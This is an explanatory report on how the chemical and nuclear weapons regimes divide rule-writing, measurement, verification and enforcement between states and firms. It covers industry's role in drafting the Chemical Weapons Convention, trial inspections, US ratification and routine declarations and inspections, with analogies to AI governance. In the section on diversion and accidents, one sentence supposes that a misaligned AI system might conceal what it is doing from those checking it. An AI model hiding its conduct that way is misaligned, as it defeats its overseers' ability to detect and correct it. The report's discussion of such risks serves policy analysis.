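# Industry-first and state-centric governance of dangerous technologies: what the chemical and nuclear regimes show for AI and biotechnology

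## Two ways to govern a dangerous technology

Societies use rules, inspections and penalties to try to keep useful but dangerous technologies from doing mass harm. Governments and firms have divided that work in two broad ways. In industry-first governance, firms design or run the rules before a state authority does, or in its place. In state-centric governance, governments set the rules, owe the obligations to one another and decide when somebody has broken them. The treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons are the usual models of state control, but the chemical and nuclear industries also run their own safety programmes. Both sectors therefore have decades of experience with both arrangements, and people who want rules for biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) are now interested in that experience.

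Two international bodies carry out inspections under the weapons treaties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its inspectors verify the destruction of old weapons and visit industrial sites to check whether governments have declared them accurately (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and verifies that states do not use it as a cover for building weapons. It can report a violator to the United Nations Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

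### Why private firms matter

Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers still need it to make plastics. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can, with more passes through the same kind of machine, enrich it for a bomb. Companies that make DNA to order supply universities and drug makers, and a customer could ask one of them for a piece of a dangerous virus. An AI model that explains chemistry to students might also help someone make a poison. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares AI with chemicals, noting that a finished chemical weapon has no legitimate use, but many of its precursors (the chemicals that go into it) do, as do the equipment and the plant, and people with harmful aims can divert all of them.

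States have therefore declined to ban the technologies outright. Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives each member state the right to make, transfer and use toxic chemicals for any purpose the treaty does not prohibit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, likewise leaves its parties an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022).

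These treaties often forbid a particular use of a material rather than the material itself. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas, and a drum of it looks the same in either case. To tell the two uses apart, an inspector has to know how much material the lawful process takes in, how much product it should yield, and how much is normally lost. The people who know this best work for the firm being inspected.

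The share of facilities in private hands varies by field. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that the United States began with a state monopoly on nuclear technology, since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material. Other governments later joined in nuclear governance, but states still made the decisions and private parties had little opportunity to take part. In AI, by contrast, commercial uses had driven development up to the time he wrote. In this respect, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, looks more like the chemical industry than like atomic energy in 1946, because private firms built the facilities and governments have become involved from outside.

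Some of those firms have already begun to write rules. In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, Sofi (2026) read the AI company Anthropic's job advertisement for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives as a sign that the industry is building its own safeguards outside the arms-control regimes. Others have looked to the state-centric model. Vermeer notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested an international body for AI like the IAEA.

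### Self-regulation, co-regulation and the ground between

Most arrangements fall between a firm's own promise and a statute. Under self-regulation, firms write, check and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. Under co-regulation, firms write or administer the detailed rules, and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them.

Australian media law has clear examples of each, which the Australian Law Reform Commission describes in *Regulatory forms*. Advertisers wrote their own code of ethics and set up their own bureau, with a board to hear complaints. Broadcasters also write their own codes, but they do so under a section of the Broadcasting Services Act, and a public regulator monitors the codes and handles unresolved complaints. The commission also describes a less clear case, in which three internet providers agreed to block a list of child-abuse web addresses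 that the public regulator had compiled. No law required them to do this, but the government was proposing to make filtering compulsory at the time. Whether this counts as an industry governing itself is partly a matter of judgement, and the commission classes it as "quasi-regulation".

McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019), in *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, a literature review for the British government, found that scholars and practitioners use "self-regulation" and "co-regulation" inconsistently. They turned to a scale by Bartle and Vass (2005), which ranks schemes by how much law and public authority stand behind them. At the strong end, a regulator and firms jointly run rules that have statutory force. The middle of the scale covers schemes with powers delegated by an authority or devolved by a parliament, followed by schemes that the state merely encourages or endorses.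 At the weak end, which Bartle and Vass call "tacit", the state has hardly any role. For dangerous technologies, a scheme's position on this scale matters more than its label, since "voluntary" can describe anything from a press release to a scheme that exists only because a minister threatened a law.

Terms such as self-regulation and co-regulation describe only a firm's relationship with its own government. A treaty also makes that government answerable to other governments for what the firm does. Unless its government has signed such a treaty, a chemical company can be strictly regulated at home and still have no obligations to foreign inspectors.

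### Four tasks

McEntaggart and colleagues name standard setting, monitoring and enforcing as tasks that a state may leave to an industry. For dangerous technologies, it is useful to split monitoring into measuring and checking the measurements, which makes four tasks. Someone writes the rules, someone measures (by weighing uranium, logging tonnes of precursor or testing an AI model), someone checks the measurements, and someone punishes violations. The main question in each of the cases that follow, from the chemical treaty to the AI companies' safety policies, is who does each task.

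Measurement and verification are separate tasks. The owner of a plant nearly always takes the measurements, because the meters are in the plant. Verification means that an outside body checks that a party does what it has promised. That body need not repeat every measurement, because checking a sample the plant cannot predict may be enough to make cheating risky. The IAEA has described itself as an "objective international auditor", which is about right, since an auditor checks books that the company keeps.

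Verification also has limits. The IAEA offers "credible" assurance rather than certainty, and relies on the risk of early detection to deter states. The Biological Weapons Convention is weaker still because it has no formal inspection process. As a result, according to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union was able to run a secret weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors revealed it.

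### Both treaties bind states, and both depend on firms

Firms helped to design the chemical treaty, but it is not an example of industry-first governance. Nuclear safeguards are state-centric in part, but that label leaves out a good deal.

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention places its duties on "each State Party", according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The government must declare the relevant chemicals and plants within 30 days of joining and every year after that, and it must let inspectors in. The treaty binds firms only through national law, and the OPCW explains that states must pass laws making prohibited conduct a crime. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 puts the treaty into law, and the national authority that applies it is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ).

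Firms take part at a level below governments. The DESNZ guidance on inspections refers to "intensive consultations" with the British chemical industry before the treaty took effect. The figures that Britain sends to the OPCW draw on submissions from companies, universities and government bodies, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

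Nuclear safeguards, the measures by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, follow a similar pattern. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for agreements with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It requires each state to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and to keep a national system of accounts. Plant operators take the measurements for those accounts (material accountancy). The agency makes full use of the national system but must also take its own measurements. If it cannot verify that all the material is still in peaceful use, its Board of Governors takes the matter up with the state. The IAEA glossary defines non-compliance as a violation "by a State", so an operator who falsifies records may put the state in breach.

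Both regimes are state-centric in that states owe the duties and answer for breaches, though firms produce much of the raw data. The difference worth studying is that chemical firms also had a recognised role in the drafting. According to Vermeer, nuclear operators had fewer such opportunities. Their interests were still taken into account, since the model agreement requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets, request only the minimum information, and avoid undue interference in plant operations.

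### Two rival claims about the firms' part

People who want firms involved in governance argue that governments lack technical knowledge. An official who has never run a reactor or a chemical works may set a threshold that covers hundreds of harmless plants and misses a dangerous one, or may require a measurement that no instrument can make. Industry engineers know where in the process a measurement is useful and what a competitor could learn from an inspection report. They can therefore design inspections that give inspectors the information they need without revealing trade secrets, and a firm that trusts the procedure will admit inspectors sooner. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Factors in determining regulatory form* lists industry knowledge, flexibility and lower cost among the claimed advantages of self-regulation and co-regulation.

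This approach can work even if firms act out of self-interest. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, has argued that a larger role for the chemical industry in the OPCW reflects a common interest rather than a conflict of interest. If investigators traced the ingredients of an attack to commercial suppliers, the whole industry's reputation could suffer.

The opposing claim starts from the firm's incentives. The firm bears the cost of every inspection, every lost day of production and every customer it has to turn away, while the victims of a nerve-gas attack are mostly strangers to it. It will therefore favour the lenient interpretation of any doubtful point, perhaps sincerely. Its expertise makes the problem worse, because its engineers know which measurement points would be informative, and the official negotiating with them cannot tell whether they have proposed those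 or useless ones.

Punishment is harder still, because an industry body that expels a member loses that member's fees and its influence over them, and a company that reports a competitor may later be reported itself. The extreme case is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public. McEntaggart and colleagues found some support for both claims, including a Canadian scheme in which industry co-sponsorship made parts of the scheme too lenient to be credible. They caution that capture also occurs under ordinary regulation, notably in finance.

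Both claims can be true because they apply to different tasks. Knowledge of the process matters most for writing rules and taking measurements. The conflict of interest does the most harm in checking compliance and punishing violations, where a firm needs no special knowledge to go easy on itself. Both matter when rules are written, because an engineer who can set a precise threshold can also set one that suits the firm. Outside inspectors are only a partial remedy because they can catch a firm that breaks a rule but can do little about a rule that is too weak.

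### Diversion and accidents

Discussions of nuclear or chemical "safety" often conflate two aims, preventing diversion and preventing accidents. Diversion is the deliberate use of peaceful materials or facilities for weapons. An accident is an unintended release, fire or explosion.

Nuclear safeguards deal with diversion. Under the IAEA's model agreement, their "exclusive purpose" is to verify that no material goes to nuclear explosives. The IAEA glossary also counts it as diversion when material leaves peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", so inspectors can raise the alarm without finding a bomb or a plan for one. Safeguards don't cover reactor safety, so a power station could account for all its fuel and still melt down. Safety rules developed separately. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 prompted agreement on international nuclear safety norms, according to Chatham House's *Breaking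 the deadlock* (2026).

The distinction between accidents and deliberate diversion affects how far a regime can rely on firms. No operator wants an accident, which can wreck the plant and turn the public against the whole industry. Firms may still spend too little on prevention, but they have good reason to tell one another about near misses. Someone who diverts material does so on purpose and will try to hide it from inspectors. The government itself may be responsible, with the operator acting on its orders. A scheme that relies on firms being candid with one another could therefore work well against accidents but be nearly useless against a weapons programme, and a good record on accidents is weak evidence that it would prevent diversion.

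AI raises both problems. Wasil and colleagues note that at the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, more than twenty governments acknowledged risks from intentional misuse and from unintentional misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. A company that stops its model from helping with nerve agents is guarding against something close to diversion. When it tests whether the model stays within its instructions, it is guarding against something closer to an accident, although a misaligned system, unlike a faulty reactor, might conceal what it is doing.

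## How chemical firms helped to write the Chemical Weapons Convention

American chemical companies at first opposed chemical disarmament. Some of them made poison gas in the First World War, and they later lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war but lets states make and store them. The United States ratified it only in 1975. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the industry was changing its mind by then. The outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War had convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their image.

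In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's main trade body, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to lose, and opposing a ban would have looked very bad. They also thought it better to help shape the treaty than to wait for diplomats to write one they disliked.

Chemical firms gained more reasons to support a treaty in the 1980s. Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale in its war with Iran, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* that people were linking the spread of such weapons to sales by private companies. Governments responded with export controls. In July 1989 a British minister told Parliament that Britain and several other producing countries had imposed controls until they could agree on a ban with verification inside industry (Hansard, 1989). American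 exporters also had to obey extra US controls on equipment and technical data, which they complained caused delays and lost them foreign business. A treaty with credible inspections might lead to lighter controls, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered this a strong incentive for firms to support it.

But chemical firms also had trade secrets to protect. They leave many processes unpatented, because a patent publishes the method, and a slightly better yield or a cheaper catalyst may keep a product profitable. The idea of foreign inspectors walking past their reactors therefore alarmed them. The CMA decided to address this concern by helping to shape the treaty. In October 1987 its board committed the industry to work for the treaty, and the association set up a group of senior executives from ten large companies who met US officials regularly.

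### The Canberra conference

*The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) explains that Britain and the United States would not accept a chemical treaty as simple as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, partly because chemical weapons had greater military value. But inspecting chemical factories raised problems that diplomats could not easily solve alone. According to *The Australia Group at 40*, published by Pearls and Irritations, the talks stalled in the 1980s over how to separate weapons-relevant chemicals from those in ordinary industrial use, and how to check compliance in a workable way.

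Australia tried to break the impasse by inviting governments and manufacturers to the same meeting, the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. About 400 delegates came, and those from industry represented about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. Counts of the governments vary between 60 and 70, and Hawke (1989), the Australian prime minister, gave the number as 65 the following week. Iran and Iraq took part, as did European industries with links to Libya's suspected weapons programme, but Libya and Syria stayed away.

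In *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons* (1989), Hawke told manufacturers that a treaty was in their commercial interest. He warned that honest traders were more likely to face suspicion and discrimination without one, and said that credible verification would let them sell freely for any civil purpose.

The industry delegates issued a seven-point statement expressing "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare". They promised to work with governments for a global ban, including the destruction of all stockpiles and weapons plants. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that many associations also said they would monitor and regulate themselves during the talks. The Los Angeles Times called the agreement a milestone because the big producers had previously disagreed about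 inspections. Delegates from developing countries were the last to agree because they feared a ban would hold back their economies.

Such a pledge was easy to make, and it did not bind any individual firm. The Canberra conference also produced something more useful, a standing forum of trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia, which then met negotiators regularly in Geneva. Will Carpenter, a retired Monsanto executive who chaired the CMA's working group, said its members had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound. Carpenter was hardly neutral, and he also sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment study. Employees of Dow, DuPont and the CMA reviewed the study, and these ties are a reason for caution where its findings favour the industry.

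The companies should not get the credit for the treaty's existence either. In the doctoral thesis *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, Moss (2001) argues that political change in the Soviet Union had a critical influence on the outcome. The case for the industry's influence has to rest on particular parts of the treaty's text.

### Trial inspections at working plants

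Governments and companies had tested the proposed procedures in more than 200 mock inspections by 1993. Non-Western states also held trials. The records of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, list one by Egypt, and East Germany submitted its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990).

The United States held its first trial inspection in February 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia. The plant made dimethyl methylphosphonate, a chemical with commercial uses that a weapons maker can convert into nerve agents. Akzo estimated that it spent 100 hours of staff time and $10,000 on preparation. Industry representatives doubted that the estimate meant much, because real inspections would involve foreigners and probably different procedures.

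The second trial, in March 1990 at the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, covered a routine inspection from start to finish. Alcolac made thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The trial began with a declaration of what the plant did, followed by a baseline visit and the preparation of a facility agreement. Such an agreement sets out where inspectors may go at a particular site, which records they may read and where they may take samples. A routine inspection then tested the arrangement. Alcolac kept its sensitive drawings in a locked container on site, so that inspectors could consult them again on later visits. The team took away some calculations and sketches for its report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

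The exercise also drew attention to the risk that a violator might divert chemicals through undeclared vessels connected to declared reactors. Citing the official report on the trial, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a facility agreement could allow random samples from such vessels. An engineer would spot this risk more readily than a diplomat would.

The third trial, in September 1990 at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana, simulated a challenge inspection, which one state requests at short notice because it suspects another. In this trial, the protection of secrets failed. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and had orders to spy on it. By looking at the equipment and reading the records, he learned enough about the process to save a competitor significant development time and money. But he was watched less closely than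 the other inspectors, and he could spend the full two and a half days spying, while a real spy on an inspection team would also have had to help inspect the plant.

The Office of Technology Assessment says the trials were a way to refine procedures, but it does not tie any of them to a specific change in the draft. The closest link is to managed access, the rules that let a site's staff hide unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The Monsanto trial used this approach in a factory. Greco reports that Britain tested a related system at four military sites and concluded that inspectors could do their job even where a state stored nuclear weapons. By late 1991 the draft rules for challenge inspections included managed access, and results like Britain's gave governments reason to believe it could work.

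Several trial reports also stressed how much depended on cooperation between inspectors and plant staff. The hosts of these trials wanted them to succeed, which is a reason for some caution. The trials could show what a visit to an honest plant would involve, but they reveal much less about how inspectors would fare against a manager who was hiding something.

### What the firms changed in the text

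In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts made the industry's most ambitious proposal, that every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients should face random inspection. Until then, the draft covered only a small fraction of the world's chemical plants, mainly those handling listed dual-use chemicals, and most of these were in Western countries. The proposal would have spread the burden of inspection to their competitors, which was no doubt part of the attraction. It would also have closed a gap, because a government could otherwise have made weapons in an ordinary plant that inspectors had no right to visit.

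Negotiators widened the regime considerably, but the associations had asked for more verification than the states would accept. The US government at first favoured the proposal, but then worried about sensitive military sites that made or stored controlled chemicals, and its negotiators narrowed the definition of the facilities to be covered. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, to protect their young industries.

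Chemical firms did not always ask for stricter verification. Greco records that the European industry federation wanted an additional type of surprise visit that would look only for the most dangerous agents. Most Western governments considered this too weak to be effective. The CMA would also have preferred to declare production in broad ranges rather than precise figures, which would have protected business information but made the declarations less accurate.

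The treaty has an annex on protecting confidential information. The inspectorate may request only the minimum information it needs, and its staff see confidential data only if their work requires it. They also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The Office of Technology Assessment says that the annex was a response to suggestions from the world chemical industry, while Greco traces it to a French working paper of 1989. Both accounts can be true, since firms needed a government to formally propose what they wanted. The annex made verification less intrusive but no more accurate, except perhaps indirectly, by making managers more willing to share their records. Greco warned that too much secrecy has drawbacks. Critics of the IAEA were already complaining that it published too little for outsiders to judge its work.

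At industry's request, negotiators included a related provision that lets a plant ask inspectors to analyse samples on site and report only whether they contain chemicals the treaty controls. Inspectors can still check for those chemicals, but competitors learn little from the results.

The industry strongly backed facility agreements, which probably did the most to make inspections more accurate and less intrusive. If a reactor contains a secret catalyst, the agreement can let inspectors sample what goes in and what comes out but not the mixture in between. It can also direct them to where samples will be informative. The danger is that the plant's owner knows in advance where they will look. Inspectors may therefore ask to go beyond the agreement if something seems wrong, and a manager who refuses has to satisfy them some other way or fall under suspicion. Sweden proposed replacing the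 agreements, which were expensive to negotiate, with a simpler system that covered more plants. The final treaty kept them for the higher-risk commercial plants and made them optional for others.

**Advance notice and time limits.** Depending on the chemicals they handle, commercial plants get either 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection that may last up to 96 hours, or 120 hours' notice of one that may last up to 24 hours. The Office of Technology Assessment credits industry experts with helping to shape the inspection procedures, but does not say who proposed these particular numbers. The notice and time limits made visits less intrusive, because staff have time to cover sensitive equipment and production returns to normal sooner. It is hard to see how they made verification more accurate. Notice also gives a violator time to clean a production line, and the Office acknowledges that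 decontamination could leave an on-site chemical test inconclusive.

### How serious was the espionage risk?

The Monsanto trial showed that an inspector could steal something valuable. But the thief would need to be on the right team at the right plant and know what to look for, while escorts followed him. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a foreign company would find it easier to hire, bribe or blackmail an employee. It concluded that inspections might "only marginally" increase the threat.

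The study also used a 1992 survey of industrial espionage, in which eleven chemical companies took part. Eight of them reported attempts to steal their secrets, 21 in all, and six of the incidents had cost them $86.25 million. Foreign firms or governments were involved in 35 percent of the incidents, and current or former employees in 37 percent. The evidence is thin, because only 246 of the 5,000 companies that received the questionnaire replied, and victims may have been more likely to answer than others. Still, the incidents happened before any treaty inspector had visited an American plant, so the industry already had a serious espionage problem and the treaty would add only a little to it.

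Western European and Japanese nuclear operators worried about their secrets when the IAEA began its work, but by 1993 no member state or operator had complained that the agency had leaked one.

Some firms faced more risk than that average, however. A large company could survive having one process stolen, but a small one might depend on a single reaction that it performed better than anyone else. Such a firm would also struggle to recover its losses, because the treaty gives the OPCW legal immunity and the first sign of a theft might be a foreign rival selling the same product for less.

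### The Senate fight of 1997

Governments began signing the treaty in January 1993, but the US Senate did not vote on it until April 1997. The Clinton administration had called off a vote the previous September because it expected to lose. By the spring the administration was short of time, because the treaty would take effect on 29 April whether or not the United States had joined.

The CMA campaigned for ratification. It had helped to write the treaty, and it also had a commercial reason to want the United States to join. Three years after the treaty took effect, member countries would have to stop trading certain chemicals with countries that had not joined. The CMA estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in export sales. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented many smaller producers, also supported ratification.

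Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition, with support from conservative groups such as the Center for Security Policy and from some smaller manufacturers. They argued that the treaty would burden American businesses with paperwork, expose trade secrets and let foreigners search private property, while governments such as Iraq's and North Korea's stayed outside it.

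The small firms' concern about cost was reasonable. The CMA's 180 members owned more than 90 percent of national capacity but were a small share of the companies the treaty would affect. The United States had about 230 custom manufacturers, generally with fewer than 100 employees, and many changed their products so often that they would have to keep revising their declarations. Small firms had also had little say in the negotiations. When the government invited 2,400 companies to seminars about the treaty in early 1993, only 110 came. The Pentagon had estimated that inspections would cost $200,000 to $500,000 at large, complex sites with highly secret work. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be too high even for such sites, since some preparation was a one-time expense and staff would get better at it.

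The objection about searches had a legal basis, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. The Supreme Court had allowed inspections without a warrant in heavily regulated industries such as mining, but it was unclear whether this reasoning covered chemical plants. The Senate therefore required a warrant whenever an owner refused entry. The government would need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. Most companies would consent anyway, so the requirement did limited damage to the inspections.

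On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions that Helms had negotiated with the treaty's supporters. Two American limits, one in that resolution and the other in the law implementing the treaty, did more to weaken the regime.

### Who asked for the American limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that may threaten national security. The treaty contains no such right. A state may limit what inspectors see during a challenge inspection, but it may not turn them away. Only the president can use the act's power of refusal, so a company cannot invoke it to protect its trade secrets.

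This power addressed the American government's long-standing concern about national security. In 1991 Greco described a growing tendency in the US administration to want a limited right of refusal, mainly for national security reasons. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that American negotiators often talked about protecting companies' information, but that shielding military and intelligence sites had been a much greater problem in the talks. The same concern had led the negotiators to narrow the industry's plan for wider inspections.

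In 1993 the companies asked Congress to exempt their data from freedom-of-information requests, create a simple way to claim compensation, and protect them from lawsuits if an inspector got hurt. The study's account of these requests mentions neither a presidential veto nor a ban on exporting samples. The 1998 act gave the companies the exemption and a route to compensation, neither of which stops an inspector from doing the job.

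Responsibility for the ban on exporting samples is less clear. One of the Senate's 28 conditions required the president to certify that no sample from an American site would go to a laboratory abroad, and the 1998 act made this law. The ban resembles the industry's earlier request for on-site analysis, and senators could cite the smaller firms' fear of espionage to support it. But it went further than the provision the industry had obtained in Geneva, which let inspectors send a sample elsewhere if the on-site result was inconclusive. Senators imposed the ban, and the administration accepted it to secure ratification. Some companies may have lobbied for it privately, but the main industry associations had been ready to support the treaty without it.

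The ban on sending samples abroad may have mattered little at first, since the OPCW observed about five years after the treaty took effect that sampling had played a smaller part in inspections than planners had expected. It would matter far more if another government accused the United States of making chemical weapons and the on-site test was inconclusive, because only a laboratory on American soil could then examine the sample.

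## Chemical declarations and plant inspections in practice

The ban on exporting samples applies only to the United States, but the inspection system covers every member state. It begins with a form that a chemical plant fills in once or twice a year. The chemicals the plant handles determine how much it must report and how likely inspectors are to visit and check the form.

### Three schedules and the plants outside them

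The treaty lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical attack (Thränert and Tucker 2007, *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons*). One small facility may make them in quantity, and a second may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work.

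Schedule 2 covers chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that could go into weapons but also have some commercial use, usually on a modest scale. Schedule 3 has 17 chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene.

The treaty also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make large amounts of organic (carbon-based) chemicals not listed on any of its schedules, such as methanol. Methanol is not useful as a weapon, but some plants in this class could switch to making chemicals that are. The declaration threshold is lower for organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because these elements often occur in chemical weapons. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

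The table shows how much of a chemical a plant must handle in a year before its government has to declare the site, and how much before the OPCW may inspect it. The Schedule 2 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the treaty's Verification Annex, titled *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The figures for Schedule 3 and the other facilities come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

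| Class | Example | Declaration above | Inspection above | Minimum notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Any approved production facility | Any declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other facilities | Methanol | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
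| Other facilities, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Dimethyl sulfoxide, a solvent | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Some Schedule 2 chemicals have much lower thresholds than thiodiglycol. For the most toxic group, the thresholds are 100 kilograms for a declaration and 1 tonne for an inspection. For BZ, a drug that armies developed to incapacitate people, they are 1 kilogram and 10 kilograms.

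The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to plants that make, process or consume a listed chemical, while the Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to plants that make one. A factory that buys 500 tonnes of phosgene and turns it into plastic therefore doesn't count as a Schedule 3 site, although any phosgene it imports will appear in the national trade figures.

### From the plant to The Hague

If a British firm uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink, it exceeds both Schedule 2 thresholds, so the government must declare the site and the OPCW may inspect it.

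The firm itself measures what it buys, uses, sells and throws away, and enters the totals in the online database of the national authority, the office that every member state must set up to apply the treaty. In Britain, a legal notice sets the firm's deadline, according to the UK government's guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention*. For a Schedule 2 plant, the declaration must give the owner, the location down to the building, the amount of the chemical and its purpose. It must also state whether the plant does only this work or can do other kinds, which matters because a flexible plant is easier to misuse.

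The national authority then combines the firm's figures with other firms' and sends them to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Figures for the past year are due within 90 days after the year ends. A forecast for the coming year is due at least 60 days before that year starts, and if a Schedule 2 or 3 plant later adds to its plans, the state must report the change at least five days before the new work begins.

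Britain's authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). It sent the OPCW its 2024 figures on 18 March 2025 and its 2026 forecast for Schedule 2 and 3 sites on 23 September 2025. It also reports the combined amounts at sites below the thresholds as national totals. States break down their imports and exports by country, so the OPCW can compare one state's reported exports with another's reported imports.

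Up to this point every number comes from the firm, and no outsider has seen the plant. The system also depends on each state having a law that requires firms to report. Of the 24 states in a UN conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, 14 have comprehensive laws to implement the treaty, five have partial laws and five have none, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Two of the five without laws have not joined the treaty.

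The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), whose members represented about 80 percent of world chemical production, also complained about uneven enforcement in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, its position paper for the treaty's 2008 review conference. It objected that more than half of the member states had not passed the necessary laws and that some plants therefore remained undeclared. The concentration at which a firm had to report a chemical in a mixture also varied by country, from 0 to 80 percent. Firms in strict countries paid compliance costs that competitors elsewhere avoided, so the ICCA had a commercial reason to want better enforcement.

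### One inspection, from notice to final report

The OPCW uses software to choose which sites to inspect, based on risk and the date of the last inspection. It notifies the national authority at least 48 hours before a visit to the ink maker, and the authority telephones the firm immediately. The UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes what happens next.

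Two to four inspectors fly in, or up to six if they plan to take samples. Officials meet them at the airport, read their mandate, and check their passports and equipment. The authority's team, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, then takes them to the plant and stays throughout.

At the plant, the firm has up to three hours to explain the site, its products and its safety rules. The inspectors arrive knowing little about the manufacturing process, so they depend heavily on this briefing. They then agree a plan with the firm and the officials, and walk through the plant. They want to see the thiodiglycol equipment, but they also commonly ask to see control rooms, disused plants, waste treatment, laboratories and first-aid rooms. The guide advises firms to expect questions about air filtration, detectors and the medicines they keep on site.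 A plant secretly making a nerve agent would probably need unusual versions of all three.

The inspectors may watch the staff take stock or draw a sample, but they don't operate any equipment themselves.

After the tour, the inspectors check the firm's records for the current year and the previous three. Their main tool is a mass balance. If the firm had 1 tonne of thiodiglycol in January, bought 16 tonnes during the year and had 2 tonnes left in December, it has to account for 15 tonnes. The inspectors add up the amounts it used in ink, sold and lost as waste. If these come to 14.7 tonnes, the firm has to explain the other 300 kilograms. Invoices and delivery notes help, because a dishonest manager would have to make them agree with the production records and with the records of suppliers and customers.

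Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors write a preliminary report. The firm and the officials can suggest corrections and ask the inspectors to remove business secrets unrelated to compliance. Before the inspectors leave, the officials check that they have erased their hard drives and are taking no documents without the firm's consent. The final report usually follows within two weeks.

Inspectors sort problems into three grades. A wrong address or an outdated product code leads to a request for further information, and the firm normally corrects it in its next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, such as a plant the firm should have declared but didn't. Inspectors record an "uncertainty", the most serious grade, when they could not confirm that chemicals had stayed in lawful use, or that nobody was making Schedule 1 chemicals, because records were missing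 or they could not get into a building. According to the guide, small discrepancies are common, more serious issues are fairly rare worldwide, and uncertainties are very rare.

The OPCW cannot fine the ink maker, but the British government can prosecute a firm that keeps inadequate records or obstructs inspectors. The national authority that escorts the inspectors also aims to demonstrate Britain's compliance, and an uncertainty would embarrass the country in front of every other member. That gives officials a reason to make firms keep proper records, but it might also tempt a less scrupulous government to help a firm explain away a discrepancy.

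### Hiding secrets without hiding violations

Under the managed access rules, staff can cover unrelated equipment, turn off screens or remove papers from an office. They can also offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet from several. The inspectors then see only part of the site, but the firm cannot choose which part.

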